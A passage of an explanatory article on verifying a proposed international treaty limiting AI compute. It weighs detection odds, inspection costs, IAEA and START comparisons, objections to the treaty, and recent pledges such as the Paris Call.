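| The country behind has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

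The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values of cooperation and monitoring without evidence to calibrate them. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter. Cheaper monitoring helps most, and would even allow an agreement between countries with equal compute, which is otherwise impossible in the model.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any period in the table. The response time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, so limiting that growth would be the obvious step. The draft treaty would let the executive council cap chip production.

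In this model, a chance of detection high enough to deter cheating is also far too low to reliably prevent it. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. That is poor protection if one success could be catastrophic, though it might be acceptable for a trade agreement.

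### What it would cost

Very little of this equipment exists beyond the laboratory. IFP reported in August 2026 that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technology to verify how others use AI chips. No organisation was responsible for having it ready when governments needed it.

IFP wants the US centre to lead a consortium with industry that would fund prototypes, run prize competitions and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can check. In the largest competition, teams would make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching others who break them. This would be a good test, since the parties to a real treaty would have the same incentives.

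A cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A one-megawatt cluster would cost about €52 million at the prices in CFG's plan for a European laboratory, so five teams would need up to €260 million of equipment. IFP hopes AI companies will donate much of the hardware and philanthropists will fund the prizes. It also wants Congress to give the US centre at least $84 million a year for all its duties, more than four times what H.R. 9363 would authorise. These are recommendations, and the consortium has no budget yet.

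The closest existing model for an inspection service is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards work has recently cost about €160 million a year from the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions, and employs around 900 people, roughly 300 of them inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors and 23,000 seals. The regular budget for safeguards therefore comes to about €230,000 a year per facility.

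An AI agency that worked the same way could check 1,000 data centres for about €230 million a year. But the draft calls for continuous verification on site. Keeping one inspector at a centre day and night would take about five people. If the United States and China each did this at all 1,000 centres, they would need 10,000 inspectors between them, who would cost €2 billion a year at €200,000 each. Moving the chips into 200 centres would reduce this to €400 million. Either sum is small beside the industry's capital spending, and recruiting thousands of inspectors who understand AI would be much harder than funding them.

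### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear material is radioactive and leaves traces. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after someone has cleaned the room. But a chip used to train a banned model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather, and its owner can erase the records of what it ran in minutes.

Inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation. For material that could go straight into a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days. The developer could then copy the finished model to other countries, and inspectors couldn't recover it as they might recover stolen plutonium.

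The political relationship would also be different. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would be checking each other, as Washington and Moscow did under the START arms treaties. But START inspectors counted missiles at military bases, and AI inspectors would work in busy commercial buildings that hold customers' data.

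Limits on AI would be easier to check than limits on nuclear weapons in one respect, because advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium. But an AI agreement would have to be more effective than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would be too many for a treaty on superintelligence.

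### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want this agreement. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits as concern grows. But in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. IFP adds that without better verification, governments that wanted to slow AI down might have to stop it altogether, because they couldn't check compliance with more precise limits.

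Many people would also object to giving Washington and Beijing a veto over AI research everywhere else. The treaty would require governments to track chips, supervise training and monitor researchers, and an authoritarian government could use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, which would be worse. That is a serious answer if superintelligence is close, but to anyone who doubts that it is, the treaty would create a certain danger to prevent a speculative one. Narrowing the treaty's powers and adding members to the council would help address these objections, though each new veto would slow decisions.

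Algorithmic progress is the hardest technical problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years a training run of about 4 × 10²² FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and 16 H100s could finish it in under a month. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips because ideas, unlike chips, don't need a building or a power supply.

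Advances in AI make an agreement harder to check. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate a substantial part of AI research, a treaty must also control how people use them. Judging by METR's November findings at Anthropic, models may already have reached that point. Checking an updated treaty would require monitoring what permitted models are working on, which would be more intrusive and expose far more private information.

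### What governments have agreed to

No government has accepted anything like the draft. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

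Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call isn't binding. Secure chips are likely to take longer than a year, but inspectors could start work before the chips are ready.

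The United States and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI, and IFP wants them to use it to prepare verification measures. Each could begin by letting the other's inspectors into one commercial data centre to count the chips and test the meters. This would require no new technology and reveal few secrets. Before negotiating limits, both governments would learn how much access they could tolerate.
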